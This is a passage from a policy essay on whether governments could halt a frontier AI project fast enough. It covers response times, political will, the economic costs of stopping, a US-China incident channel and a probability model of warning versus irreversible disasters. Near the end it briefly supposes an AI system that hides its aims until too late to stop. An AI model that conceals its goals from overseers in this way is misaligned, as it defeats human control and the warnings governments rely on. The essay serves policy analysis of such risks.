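Outsiders are unlikely to hear about the project on its first day, so the last column is more realistic. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal suggested response times of 23 and 106 days, if a government took two weeks to decide and act. At the halfway point, a 106-day response would be too slow if research speed doubled every six months or faster. A 23-day response would still be in time if research speed doubled every month, but with only three days to spare.

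These figures are invented, and research may not speed up so smoothly. Experiments take time however clever the researcher is, and a company can't double its supply of chips every month. But whenever research accelerates, more of the progress comes towards the end, so officials who wait for better evidence have less time to act on it.

Governments could also use AI to speed up their own work, for example by searching a company's records for warning signs. AI would help less with persuading a president, a judge or a sceptical cabinet. Governments could save more time by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a stop and who could order it, as California has done for driverless cars.

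### Would a government want to?

Trump has repeatedly refused to slow AI down. In late September 2026 he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. His administration had shut down Fable in June, but officials presented that order as a way to keep a powerful American technology from foreign militaries. A president can support such an order and still dismiss a warning about losing control of AI as another demand to slow down.

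The administration also disliked Anthropic. The two had been fighting since February over military uses of Claude, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to break with the company. An official told Axios that other companies' models didn't reach the level Mythos had set, which would be a legitimate reason to single Anthropic out. Nobody outside the administration can tell how much the hostility mattered, but if it mattered a lot, officials might be much slower to act against a company they like.

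Even so, the order seems to have made other companies more careful with the government. One person familiar with the episode called it "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models for the government before their general release in July, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* says the government mandated this preview. Trump's executive order on AI rules out mandatory licensing, though, so the arrangement depends on companies expecting the government to act again.

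Stopping a project also costs money, and the cost grows as more of the economy depends on AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on people around the world adopting their best models, so lasting restrictions could hurt the whole American industry. After a few days without two models from one company, Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to end the dispute quickly for a similar reason. Halting all frontier training for a year would also hurt chipmakers, cloud companies and their millions of shareholders.

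The government needs the models too. When it began to relax the controls, federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos back. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces come to rely on a model for daily work, switching it off could itself cause a crisis.

Many critics of the Fable order worried most about China. The R Street Institute argued that the United States can't win the AI race if its leading companies are subject to politicians' whims. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that anything that stops the technology's development will leave America behind. This is a serious argument against stopping a project that is merely risky, especially if a less careful rival would take its place. It is much weaker when the developers are losing control of the project, because an AI nobody controls doesn't give its country a lead.

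On 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel through which the two countries would report AI incidents to each other. If the United States had to stop one of its projects, it could use the channel to explain what had gone wrong and ask whether a Chinese project had the same fault. That might make stopping less frightening. But the channel doesn't oblige either country to stop a project, and each would have to decide whether to believe the other.

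### Waiting for a disaster

A defender of the objection can accept that political will is weak now but argue that a visible disaster would strengthen it. Governments have reversed themselves quickly after accidents, even distant ones. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear power plants. Within four days of the earthquake that struck Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, it ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down.

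One disaster doesn't always make regulators stop the use of a dangerous product. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, regulators let the other planes keep flying. Evidence from the crash pointed to the flight control system, but American regulators thought new instructions for pilots would be enough while Boeing fixed it. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States did so two days after China.

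The response to AI incidents so far looks more like the months after the first crash. The break-ins of 2026 led to inquiries, lawsuits and new bills, but no government is known to have ordered a developer to stop a project because of them. The one order that stopped a model concerned a jailbreak that hadn't led to any known harm.

The warning also has to come early enough for governments to act on it. Suppose disasters that would change politicians' minds happen at an average rate of $w$ a year, and irreversible ones at a rate of $u$ a year. If the two are independent and governments need $R$ years to respond, the chance that a warning comes first and leaves them enough time is

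$$\frac{w}{w+u}\,e^{-uR}.$$

If warning disasters happen every two years on average, irreversible ones every ten, and a government takes a year to respond, the chance that it finishes responding to a warning before an irreversible disaster is about 75%. If faster progress made both kinds five times as frequent, the chance would fall to about 51%, even though warnings would still be five times as common as irreversible disasters. At that faster pace, a government prepared to respond in two weeks would raise the chance to about 82%.

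This calculation is generous to the objection because it assumes that a warning about one danger will lead governments to deal with the others. A system that was hiding its aims might give no warning until it was too late to stop it. Misuse is much more likely to cause an obvious disaster first, such as a cyberattack that uses a public model to help shut down hospitals. Governments might respond by restricting which models companies can release, and companies could comply by keeping their most powerful models for themselves.
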